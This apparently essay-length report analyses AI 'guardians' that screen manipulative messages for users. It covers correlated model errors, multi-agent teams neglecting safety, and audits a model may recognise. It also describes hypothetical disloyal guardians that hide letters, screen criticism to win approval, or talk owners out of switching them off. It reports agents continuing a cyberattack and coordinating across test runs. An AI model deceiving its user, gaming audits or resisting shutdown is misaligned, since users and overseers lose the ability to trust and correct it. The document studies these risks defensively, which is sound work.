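Hurwicz mentions other ways to end the chain. Some people, whom he calls "intervenors", have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough influence to discourage it in others. Voters can act as the highest guardians by voting out officials who tolerate it. Some rules need no human guard because a physical device enforces them, such as one that slashes the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Voters are a weak check on a system that influences what they hear. Hurwicz ranks physical devices as perhaps the least important of his remedies, but they may be more useful here because persuasion doesn't work on them.

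### Trusting a copy of yourself

Gwern would end the regress at the first guardian, because a guardian that faithfully copies its owner should need no more checking than she does. He defines a person by personality, values and preferences rather than by memories or a body. As long as the model captures all three, he writes, "you can trust it as much as you trust yourself".

Gwern leaves it to the owner to check whether the model represents her accurately, and suggests measuring how well it predicts her, how often she endorses its answers and how much she edits its drafts. These measures mostly reflect ordinary cases, so a model that acted against her interests in ten of 73,000 messages could still score almost perfectly. If the guardian has slowly changed what she thinks, her endorsements will also make it look more faithful than it is.

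Trusting a guardian as much as oneself may not be enough, since the great-aunt no longer trusted herself with her own calls. A copy of her without her weaknesses would protect her better, but the altered part would no longer be her, so she would need another reason to trust it.

An AI guardian with exactly the same values as its user could still wrong her, just as people who share values can wrong each other when one controls what the other knows. The guardian could hide a letter from her, which she can't do to herself. It also has no savings to lose, so it doesn't bear the consequences of its mistakes as she does of hers.

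Gwern thinks that the major differences between people in personality and moral values might take only kilobits to describe. If so, most of what is in her guardian would come from the underlying model, which millions of other guardians may share. If that model can't detect a certain trick, neither her guardian nor her neighbour's will, however closely each copies its owner.

### Several guardians at once

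Guardians are much less effective at checking one another if they share weaknesses. If three guardians each miss 10 percent of manipulative messages, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1 percent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), or one message in a thousand. If they instead run on the same model, and that model can't detect 5 percent of manipulative messages, each guardian may still miss 10 percent overall, but all three miss that 5 percent, plus about 0.01 percent by chance. About 50 manipulative messages in a thousand then get past all three, and adding a hundred more guardians of the same kind would not bring the number below 50.

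The result also depends on how many guardians must object to stop a message. The table assumes that the owner gets 200 harmless messages a day, that each guardian wrongly objects to 2 percent of them, and that the guardians' errors are independent.

| Who stops a message | Manipulation missed, independent mistakes | Manipulation missed, 5% undetectable by all | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single guardian | 10% | 10% | 4 a day |
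| Any one of three guardians | 0.1% | 5.0% | About 12 a day |
| At least two of three guardians | 2.8% | 5.8% | About one every four days |

A majority vote nearly eliminates false alarms, but it lets two guardians with the same fault outvote a third that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much accuracy a vote can lose this way. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

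Buying guardians from different companies should help, though perhaps not by much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often pairs of models accept the same false claim. If the models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

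If two guardians each miss 10 percent of cases, they both miss the same case with probability 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 on one way of reading the models' judgements, which in this example would reduce joint misses from about 4.2 to 3.3 percent. In the actual tests, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and on another way of reading the judgements it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. An accurate second guardian may therefore be a better choice than one that merely comes from a different family. The tests used factual claims, and models may differ more or less when judging manipulative messages.

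*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were more accurate or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Better guardians may therefore miss less manipulation but also be less able to catch one another's mistakes.

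An owner has no list of which messages were manipulative, but she could still detect some errors that guardians share. Gorbett and colleagues give models two opposite claims, exactly one of which is true. If two models both accept both claims, they must share a mistake, even if nobody knows which claim is true. In their illustration, two models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those pairs they also accept the true one. The test detects those six errors and misses the other four. It would not detect guardians that were consistently wrong, so a provider could pass it by training its guardian to be consistent.

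Guardians can also fail together because each leaves the work to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine agents (a project manager and eight programmers) running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the result showed which goal the agents had given up.

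With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but at most about 5 for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour in one team therefore poorly predicts its behaviour in another.

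The researchers had a language model read the agents' transcripts for signs of diffusion of responsibility, where members of a group leave a problem to one another. In the sepsis task, teams tested the finished program less often than single agents, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap between single agents and teams in that task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

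Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe, and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the project. The document seems to have made the agents more cautious, and the safety lead made it more likely that someone would test the program and fix it.

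Three guardians may likewise each assume that another has looked into the nephew's plea for money. Making one guardian responsible for the final decision would help, but that guardian would then need its own checker. Rotating the job would at least limit how long a bad guardian held it. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, and all their agents were trying to cooperate, but guardians that check one another also have to cope with a disloyal member.

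A disloyal guardian might recruit the others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that decided to continue a real cyberattack and cited its peers' actions as justification. It also reports that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with other agents across separate test runs. Hurwicz's circle requires guards that act independently of one another, and copies of one model may fail to do so.

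### What inspection can show

Some checks are much simpler than the systems they check, so fewer layers of oversight are needed. A phone can verify a digital signature with arithmetic, so a guardian can't use flattery to get a false one accepted.

One check on a guardian is hardware attestation, in which a sealed server signs a statement about the program it is running. This can show that the provider has not replaced the program that auditors examined, but the owner still has to trust the auditors' judgment and the chip's manufacturer. Continual learning adds a difficulty, because a guardian that trains on its owner's messages every day will have different weights in June from those the auditors approved in January. Attestation could confirm which weights the guardian started with and which program trained it, but not what it had learned from, for example, a swindler's emails over several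 months.

Gwern's design would keep the guardian's interactions in an append-only log, which the guardian could add to but not rewrite. A new model could be trained from this log at any time, so an auditor could retrain the guardian without one broker's emails and see whether its assessment of the broker changed. But the test would work only if the log was complete, and the auditor would see much of the owner's private life.

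Open weights let outsiders run any test on a model without asking its provider. But nobody can spot a loyalty, such as a preference for one broker, by reading billions of numbers, so outsiders have to find a situation where that loyalty affects the model's behavior.

Audits put a model through many situations and look for misbehaviour. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its pre-release audits can catch "an overt saboteur", meaning a model trained to sabotage the company openly. A guardian that is honest about everything except one broker would be harder to catch. A capable model may also recognise the audit. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it had realised that it was being tested.

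A model that passes a test honestly may still behave differently outside it. Jack Lindsey writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) describes training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of Anthropic's tests. The model misbehaved less on that test but did no better on separate audits. Anthropic calls this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Training on documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow, and on stories about admirable AIs, generalised better. A provider that trained its guardian until it passed a manipulation test would therefore have learned little about how the guardian behaves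 with a lonely owner.

Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. A guardian might write that it blocked a letter to spare its owner distress when it actually did so because the letter criticised the guardian. Lindsey explains that this work is becoming more urgent because capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

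In principle, interpretability could reveal the real reason. But progress has been hard enough that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards more practical problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic. Detectors that read a model's internal activity can also fail on unfamiliar material, which an attacker would choose. Gorbett and colleagues tested detectors of shared errors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best supervised detector scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of claims, but detectors scored only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets.

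### Duties of loyalty

The law has long given doctors and other experts duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, known as fiduciary duties, because the people who rely on them can't easily judge their advice. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that online companies that collect intimate information about their users should have similar duties. A guardian's provider fits this description better than most companies, because it asks users for trust as well as information.

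Anthony Aguirre and colleagues extended the idea to AI in *AI Loyalty* (2020). They call a system loyal to the extent that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, disclose those that remain and put the user's interests first. They expect loyalty to be a selling point and possibly a subject of regulation. But buyers can't compare two guardians' loyalty the way they compare prices, so the market rewards loyalty only if someone can measure it.

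Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a company that earns its money from targeted advertising can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. They also feared that the proposal would make dominant platforms look respectable and distract lawmakers from breaking them up or changing how they earn money. Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when shareholders would profit from breaking it, so a legal duty to users would come first. That answers the formal conflict, but the commercial pressure would remain, though it would be weaker for a guardian that earned nothing from advertisers.

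Legal duties need enforcement, which Hurwicz calls successful when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them. If a provider could earn $10 million by secretly favouring one broker, and had a 2 percent chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million to make the scheme unprofitable on average. Courts rarely impose such penalties on a small company, which could not pay them anyway. Inspection and legal duties therefore support each other. If inspection raised the chance of being caught to 50 percent, the penalty would only have to exceed $20 million.

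It may also be unclear who owes the duty. A guardian might use one company's translation agent and another's scam detector to assess a suspicious message. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that emerging rules on liability assume a single agent, although companies already combine agents from several developers. If the scam detector was corrupt, the guardian's provider could blame the company that supplied it. Making the provider answerable for everything the guardian does would give the owner one company to sue and give the provider a reason to choose its suppliers carefully.

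Developers have written rules against manipulation for their own models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign. Companies that build on Claude may restrict what it does but may not turn it against their users' basic interests. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant to steer users towards its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or through selective emphasis.

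These rules overlap but differ. The guardian with the public three-in-seven rule, for example, might satisfy the first rule but would still conceal relevant facts. Written rules give outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but they don't guarantee that training has made the model follow them, and the company can rewrite them. An owner who wanted an enforceable commitment would need the rules in her contract.

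### Leaving a guardian

Exit differs from the other remedies, which all require someone to judge the guardian correctly. If leaving is easy, an owner who suspects her guardian is disloyal can leave without having to prove it, so providers have a reason to avoid arousing suspicion.

The user needs to be able to switch the guardian off without its cooperation, for example with a physical button or a phone setting that the guardian can't change. Like Hurwicz's car-park device, this works whatever anyone says. If the guardian could ask whether she was sure, and draw on what it knew about her fears to argue for staying on, it would be using her trust to keep her from switching it off.

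She also needs to be able to switch guardians without starting over. Gwern's log would allow this, since a new model could learn from the same record. She should transfer the original messages but not the old guardian's interpretations of them, or the new one may repeat its mistakes. Providers have little reason to make switching easy, so regulators might have to require a standard format, as some already do for phone numbers and bank accounts.

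The freedom to leave a guardian may not protect a user from skilful manipulation, because she may be content to stay. She therefore also needs a second opinion that the guardian doesn't screen, on a schedule rather than only when she has doubts. Suppose her guardian acts disloyally ten times a year, at random, and a second guardian from another company sees all her messages for one month of the year. The chance that at least one of the ten acts falls in that month is 1 − (11/12)^10, or about 58 percent, compared with a 1.4 percent chance of finding one by reviewing 100 random decisions herself. The second guardian would still have to recognise the act as disloyal, and the first must not know which month is being checked, or it could behave well during that month.

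A person could give the second opinion instead. The great-aunt could have lunch with her daughter every month and talk about what she had been reading. Her daughter may be less expert than any AI guardian, and may have her own interest in the inheritance. But she is unlikely to share the guardian's faults, and the guardian can't edit what she says in person.

### "Your guardian is deceiving you"

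A woman gets a message from a stranger that reads "Your guardian is deceiving you." The sender may be a former employee of the provider who has discovered something terrible, or a swindler who wants her to switch off her guardian.

Her guardian's reaction won't tell her which. A loyal guardian has a good reason to block the message, since most such messages could well be attacks, and a disloyal one has an even better reason. Both would deny the accusation if she asked. Reading the message herself doesn't help much either. Suppose one guardian in a hundred is disloyal. In a given year, half the owners of disloyal guardians get a true warning, and a fifth of the owners of loyal guardians get a false one. The chance that her warning is true is

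0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 2.5 percent.

She would usually be right to ignore it. If everyone obeyed such messages, a swindler could remove any household's protection with one sentence. But no warning could expose a disloyal guardian if everyone ignored them.

She should choose a response that makes sense whether or not the message is true. She can leave the guardian on, put off any large payment, and take the accusation to someone she chose in advance, using a number she already had. If the message is an attack, she has lost a day or two and the swindler has gained nothing. If it is true, an outsider has a chance to find out before she loses more money. People already do this with banks when they call the number on the back of the card instead of the one in the text message.

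The guardian shouldn't judge accusations against itself. If it had to pass every message containing one to her chosen checker, a swindler could get anything past it by adding a line of criticism. It would be safer to pass on the accusation and its evidence but still hold back links, attachments and requests for money. On the numbers above, the checker would investigate about forty accusations for each disloyal guardian found. That is reasonable if a check takes an hour, but a swindler could make this unworkable by sending an accusation every day.

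The checker can cope with this by giving priority to accusations that are easy to test. "Your guardian hid the consumer group's warning of 3 May" takes a few minutes to check against the group's website, while "Your guardian is lying to you" contains no detail to check. An honest warner who knows only that something is wrong will therefore wait longer than one who can cite a date and a document.

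Guardians will also have reason to prepare their owners for this attack, but doing so is uncomfortably similar to how Nguyen's cult leader warns his followers about critics in advance. A loyal guardian can say "Someone may try to turn you against me" as useful advice, and a disloyal one can use the same words to control its owner. A loyal guardian can do better by also telling its owner whom to ask, and by making sure the owner can reach that person without going through the guardian.

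### Many guardians or one enforcer

These remedies work differently for a central enforcer.

| Remedy | Many personal guardians | One central enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each guardian can try to copy one person | One system can't copy people who disagree |
| Plurality | Neighbours can compare guardians from different makers | Internal copies can check one another but may share faults |
| Inspection | Auditors can't study every guardian closely | The best auditors can concentrate on one system |
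| Duty | Courts can punish a provider | The system may influence what judges and lawmakers learn |
| Exit | One owner can leave alone | People have to replace it together |

The enforcer's main advantage is that it is easier to inspect. A hundred million dollars would pay for a very thorough audit of one system, or for one dollar's worth of checking on each of a hundred million guardians. The difference is smaller if most guardians share a few underlying models, because auditors could examine each model once and then check only what each guardian had learned from its owner. But the guardians would then also share more faults.

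Human overseers may also be too slow for an enforcer that makes millions of decisions an hour. Gwern imagines AI systems that emulate every member of the US Congress and could hold an emergency debate while the members slept. A similar emulated legislature could oversee an enforcer at any hour. Someone would still have to check that each emulator represented its member faithfully, and if all of them ran on the enforcer's own model, there might be less real disagreement among them than there appeared to be.

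The enforcer does worst on ease of exit. A woman who distrusts her personal guardian can turn it off herself, but to remove an enforcer she would have to persuade millions of others, and the enforcer would decide whether her message counted as manipulation. A false claim that the enforcer is deceiving people could also do far more damage than a false claim about one guardian, because if it succeeded, everyone would lose protection at once.

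A small central body that only investigated reported accounts would be easier to guard. It would not control ordinary messages, so guardians from different makers could still deliver criticism of it. It would be easier still to guard if it could not approve, update or switch off the guardians, since they could then report its mistakes without its permission.

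## Dependence on a guardian and what it does to autonomy

Suppose all the checks work, and the great-aunt has an AI guardian that is honest, accurate and loyal. It stops the swindlers and never steers her, and she answers the phone again. But she relies on it for every call, and after ten years she can't imagine picking up without it. Whether she has lost any autonomy depends on how autonomy is defined.

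In one sense, a person is autonomous if she chooses by values she endorses on reflection. The guardian probably makes the great-aunt more autonomous in this sense, because her money goes to her grandchildren instead of a scammer posing as a tax official. Autonomy can also require the skills to judge things for oneself, and her skills may have faded through disuse. A third view is that autonomy means not being subject to anyone's unchecked power. On that view, she must be able to stop her guardian if it behaves badly, even if it has always behaved well.

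### Choosing by one's own values

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, press her into ranking economic needs above wildlife, or write her a public comment that doesn't express what she thinks.

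In the last case she still knows how to write a comment, so people can be disempowered without losing any skill. Losing a skill doesn't always disempower someone either. A person who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but owns a GPS device still gets where she wants to go. Sharma and colleagues object to deference only when it distorts a person's beliefs, values or actions. By this standard, a guardian that exposes the false report about scrubland makes its owner more autonomous, however much she depends on it.

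The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for these distortions in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software. The researchers mostly measured potential because they saw each conversation in isolation and rarely knew what the user valued or did next. In 0.048 percent of conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and they think this figure is probably an underestimate.

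Claude was working as an ordinary assistant in these conversations, but the riskiest ones resemble a guardian's daily work. Potential distortion most often concerned what other people were thinking. Users asked things like "is this manipulation", and in the severe cases Claude confidently labelled their partners manipulative or abusive after hearing only one side. A guardian has to answer that question all the time. If the great-aunt's daughter writes to urge her to move closer, the guardian could point out that the letter leaves out the cost of moving, but it should let the great-aunt decide whether her daughter is being pushy or loving.

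Another risk is that a guardian writing on its owner's behalf will say something she doesn't mean. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and told the model things like "it wasn't me". An emulator would probably imitate its owner's style better, but it could still misrepresent what she means.

Conversations in which users relied heavily on the model also had more potential for distortion. At the extreme, users asked whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user's human support had collapsed. This is only a correlation, and people may turn to AI because they are already isolated. It is still a good reason for people who rely on an AI guardian to keep seeing family and friends.

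### Judging for oneself

The best-known evidence that people lose skills to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot these growths. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one precancerous growth or cancer in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 percent of the 648 procedures they performed without AI.

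AI may not have caused the fall, because the study was not randomised and the patients in the two periods differed somewhat. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the doctors may have been tired or rushed, because the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, nearly doubled after AI was introduced. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may only have changed their habits.

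*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
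|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's performance had changed significantly from beginning to end. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided work was measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

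Judging news is closer to a guardian's work. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people sort real news items from fake ones in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged a few items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to correct their mistakes, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. But their accuracy on the new items fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last, almost entirely because they got worse at spotting fakes.

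Participants' scores fell by only 6.8 points on the items they judged before talking to the chatbot, a drop that could easily be chance. They seem to have regained much of their ability between sessions. The study had no group that did the same tests without a chatbot, so boredom could explain some of the decline.

Experiments on other tasks had similar results. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. AI improved their results while they had it, but once it was removed they did worse and were more likely to give up. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked a simulated AI for help more often when asking cost them less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone,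 though this may be because weaker solvers asked more. The paper concludes that how much people keep thinking for themselves may matter more than whether they use AI.

To resist manipulation, a person has to notice that something is wrong, check it, and refuse. Noticing manipulation is like looking for growths during a colonoscopy, because the target is rare and an alarm makes it tempting to stop looking. Checking takes persistence, and Liu's results make it plausible that someone used to instant verdicts would call the bank to check but hang up before it answered. None of these studies measured the ability to refuse a friendly manipulator, and none included an opponent who adapts to avoid detection, as a swindler does when he changes his story.

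Most people may also have less skill to lose than a doctor does. In the experiment with the barking cartoon dog, Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that participants flagged only 4 percent of flattering replies but followed 77 percent of the recommendations that came with flattery. Participants who did better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more manipulative messages but were no less likely to do what those messages recommended. Keeping people good at recognising tricks may therefore do little to help them resist.

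Not everyone may need these skills. In his 1985 paper "Epistemic Dependence", the philosopher John Hardwig argued that relying on other people for knowledge is normal and rational. If a doctor has good evidence that a drug works, and her patient has good reason to believe she has it, then the patient has good reason to believe the drug works, even if he has never seen the evidence and couldn't follow it. Someone who insisted on judging everything for himself would end up with worse-founded beliefs. Scientists depend on one another in the same way, and Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors. By his argument, the great-aunt was rational to let her daughter judge her callers.

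Hardwig's patient still needs a reason to trust his doctor. He can ask other patients or see another doctor, and his own doctor doesn't control what they tell him. A guardian's owner can't be sure that her guardian isn't controlling what others tell her, so even if she lets it judge callers, she needs to know when to ask someone else about the guardian itself. That is far less to learn than how to spot every trick, and the skill is much easier to maintain.

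### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the example of a slave whose kind master never beats him and lets him go where he likes. Pettit says this slave is not free at all, because the master could interfere whenever he chose. The slave would be free, for as long as the master's mood lasted, if freedom meant only that nobody interferes. Pettit calls the master's power domination, which he defines as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices that another person could make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected.

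*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies this to superintelligent AI. It starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Making such an AI benevolent would change how it used its power, but people would still be at its mercy.

Sparrow thinks that an AI that asks people what they want and then does it would still dominate them. A government that listens to its citizens is compatible with their freedom only because they can overthrow it if it stops listening, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. He also doubts that anyone could build an AI that can never want to act against us, and warns that its fixed idea of our interests might come to differ from our own. He concludes that concern for freedom gives us strong reason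 to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

His argument applies almost unchanged to a central enforcer that nobody can remove, but it is weaker against a personal guardian with an off switch. Pettit allows that power need not be arbitrary if the people subject to it can effectively contest it. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes a similar test of whether rules and procedures reliably give the person affected control over how the power is used. A guardian whose owner can inspect it, challenge its decisions and leave it would do well on this test.

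But she has to be able to use the switch. An employee with no savings and no other job offers is free to resign but still has to humour her boss. Similarly, an owner who can't face a phone call without her guardian doesn't dare to use the switch. Losing a skill can therefore make her less free, even if the skill was worth little in itself. She doesn't have to relearn it to leave safely, since a second guardian or a patient daughter could help her instead.

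Defenders of guardians can also use Pettit's argument. If a persuader could talk the great-aunt into anything, it would have power over her choices even if it never called, and she couldn't contest that power. Without a guardian, she would be subject to every such persuader. Pettit himself wants the state to protect people from private domination, and wants citizens to check the state so that it doesn't dominate them instead. The same reasoning supports a guardian that its owner can control, but not one she can't dismiss, because that guardian would dominate her in place of the persuaders. The argument also depends on persuaders having that much power. A caller doesn't dominate someone who can hang up on him, and no experiment has shown reliable control over a chosen person's beliefs.

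Luck is willing to accept some domination. He observes that Sparrow's reasoning would also give us reason to hope that God doesn't exist, because even a perfectly good God could interfere in our lives without our control. Anyone who would welcome a good God must therefore reject part of the argument, and Luck suggests rejecting the claim that we should want to be completely free. He imagines a decadent humanity about to wipe out alien civilisations, and argues that an AI that could stop us would be better than one that couldn't, even though we would be less free. Parents also have power over their children that the children can't control, but few people would abolish parenthood for that reason.

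Luck accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power. The AI he describes also steps in to protect others, whereas a guardian mostly protects its owner. Stopping the owner from killing someone is much easier to justify than stopping her from giving her savings to a preacher.

### Training as well as shielding

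A guardian that catches 99 percent of manipulative messages would let fewer than one a year reach the woman who gets 200 messages a day, so she would get almost no practice at resisting manipulation.

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire found that sheltering beliefs from challenge can make them fragile. He studied beliefs that hardly anyone in America questioned, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. These beliefs were surprisingly easy to shake, because people had never had to defend them. People who first read a weak attack and a reply to it resisted a strong attack better than people who had read only arguments in favour. McGuire called this inoculation, after the way a weakened virus prepares the body for a real infection.

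*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 analysis of many such studies, which found that the protection extends to arguments the treatment didn't mention. More recent treatments usually teach people about manipulation techniques. In the online game Bad News, players learn how misinformation works by producing it.

Teaching people to resist manipulation has had encouraging but uneven results. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation helped participants tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies with 7,286 people, in which training against emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it, but no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used static material such as posts and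 headlines. When Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran their own test with a live chatbot, a lesson beforehand had no reliable effect on what people did.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a lesson in which participants play a language model going through training. Afterwards, AI persuaded them less. They seemed better at distinguishing manipulative persuasion from the helpful kind, and they didn't reject everything the AI told them. They also knew more about AI, but that knowledge didn't predict how well they resisted persuasion, so it is unclear why the lesson worked.

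A guardian could run its own course of inoculation. With its owner's permission, it could send her a harmless fake scam every week or two, like those many employers send their staff, and explain the trick straight afterwards. It could make the fakes harder to spot as she improved. To do this well, it would have to learn which tricks work on her, and a corrupt guardian or a thief could use that record to manipulate her. The training also couldn't prepare her for a method of persuasion that nobody has discovered yet.

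Another way to train her is to ask questions. In 2020 the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an AI "Socratic assistant" to help people reason about moral decisions. They rejected AI that would make the decisions for people. They were also dissatisfied with AI that would work out what a person should do from the values she states, because she would learn little from being given the answer. Their assistant would ask what evidence she had, what she meant by a word, and whether her conclusion followed. Forethought sketches a similar coach that asks probing questions and pushes back, but leaves the decision to its user.

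When the plea for $2,000 arrives from the nephew's account, a Socratic guardian would ask the aunt how she could find out who wrote it, rather than tell her it was probably a scam. Rani and colleagues found some evidence for this approach. When their chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own (a correlation of 0.46), and when it gave the answer at the start, they tended to be worse (−0.31). These correlations don't show that the questions caused the improvement. During the conversations, guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy, although that could be chance.

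If the pattern is real, a guardian has to choose between protecting its owner now and preparing her for later. If she is about to send $2,000 to a swindler, it should warn her first and save its questions for the next day. If she is reading a rumour about a celebrity, it can give her time to work out the truth herself. Lara and Deckers were thinking of someone with time to reflect, which a swindler tries to prevent.

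### Two people switch off their guardians

Imagine two women of fifty, Vera and Joan, who hold exactly the same beliefs. They think vaccines are safe, read the same newspaper and belong to the same church, and each is happy with her views on reflection. Vera has had a guardian since she was five, while Joan got hers last year. Then they both switch their guardians off.

That evening each of them receives a clever argument that a common childhood vaccine causes brain damage. Joan has met a cruder version before and remembers what was wrong with it. Vera has never heard anyone attack vaccines, so her belief in them is as untested as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. She may give it up within the hour. Or she may dismiss the argument because it is unfamiliar, and the next day dismiss a true warning about a contaminated batch for the same reason.

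Vera's belief depended on her guardian's continued presence in a way that Joan's didn't. Before the argument arrived, it was just as true as Joan's, and nobody had manipulated her into it. Hardwig would say it was also just as rational, if her guardian deserved her trust. Growing up with a guardian needn't create this dependence. If Vera's guardian had shown her mild versions of the arguments against vaccines at school, with replies, she might cope as well as Joan, or better if Joan has spent her life avoiding arguments. The thought experiment therefore counts against guardians that only shield people.

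A week later, both women vote to switch their guardians back on. Joan can compare two kinds of life that she knows well, but Vera has lived without a guardian only for that one frightening week.

### Consent from people whose beliefs a guardian has screened

When millions of people like Vera vote to keep their guardians, their approval is good evidence that the guardians are good only if bad guardians would get less of it. Suppose a guardian is equally likely to be good or bad, and 90 percent of the owners of good guardians approve of them. If only 30 percent of the owners of bad guardians approve, one owner's approval raises the chance that her guardian is good from 50 to 75 percent (0.9/1.2). But if bad guardians get 85 percent of their owners to approve by screening out criticism, her approval raises it only to about 51 percent (0.9/1.75). Counting more votes wouldn't help much unless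 someone knew how much approval a good guardian would get.

Sharma and colleagues have evidence that approval ratings can miss this kind of harm. In a separate set of more than half a million conversations that users had rated, users approved of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than average. Approval was also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was far below average where they had acted against their values, partly because the researchers identified those cases by expressions of regret. People regret a message that ruins a friendship, but they can't tell that a belief is false by how it feels. A vote might therefore expose a guardian that blocks job offers but miss one that leaves out half of a political argument.

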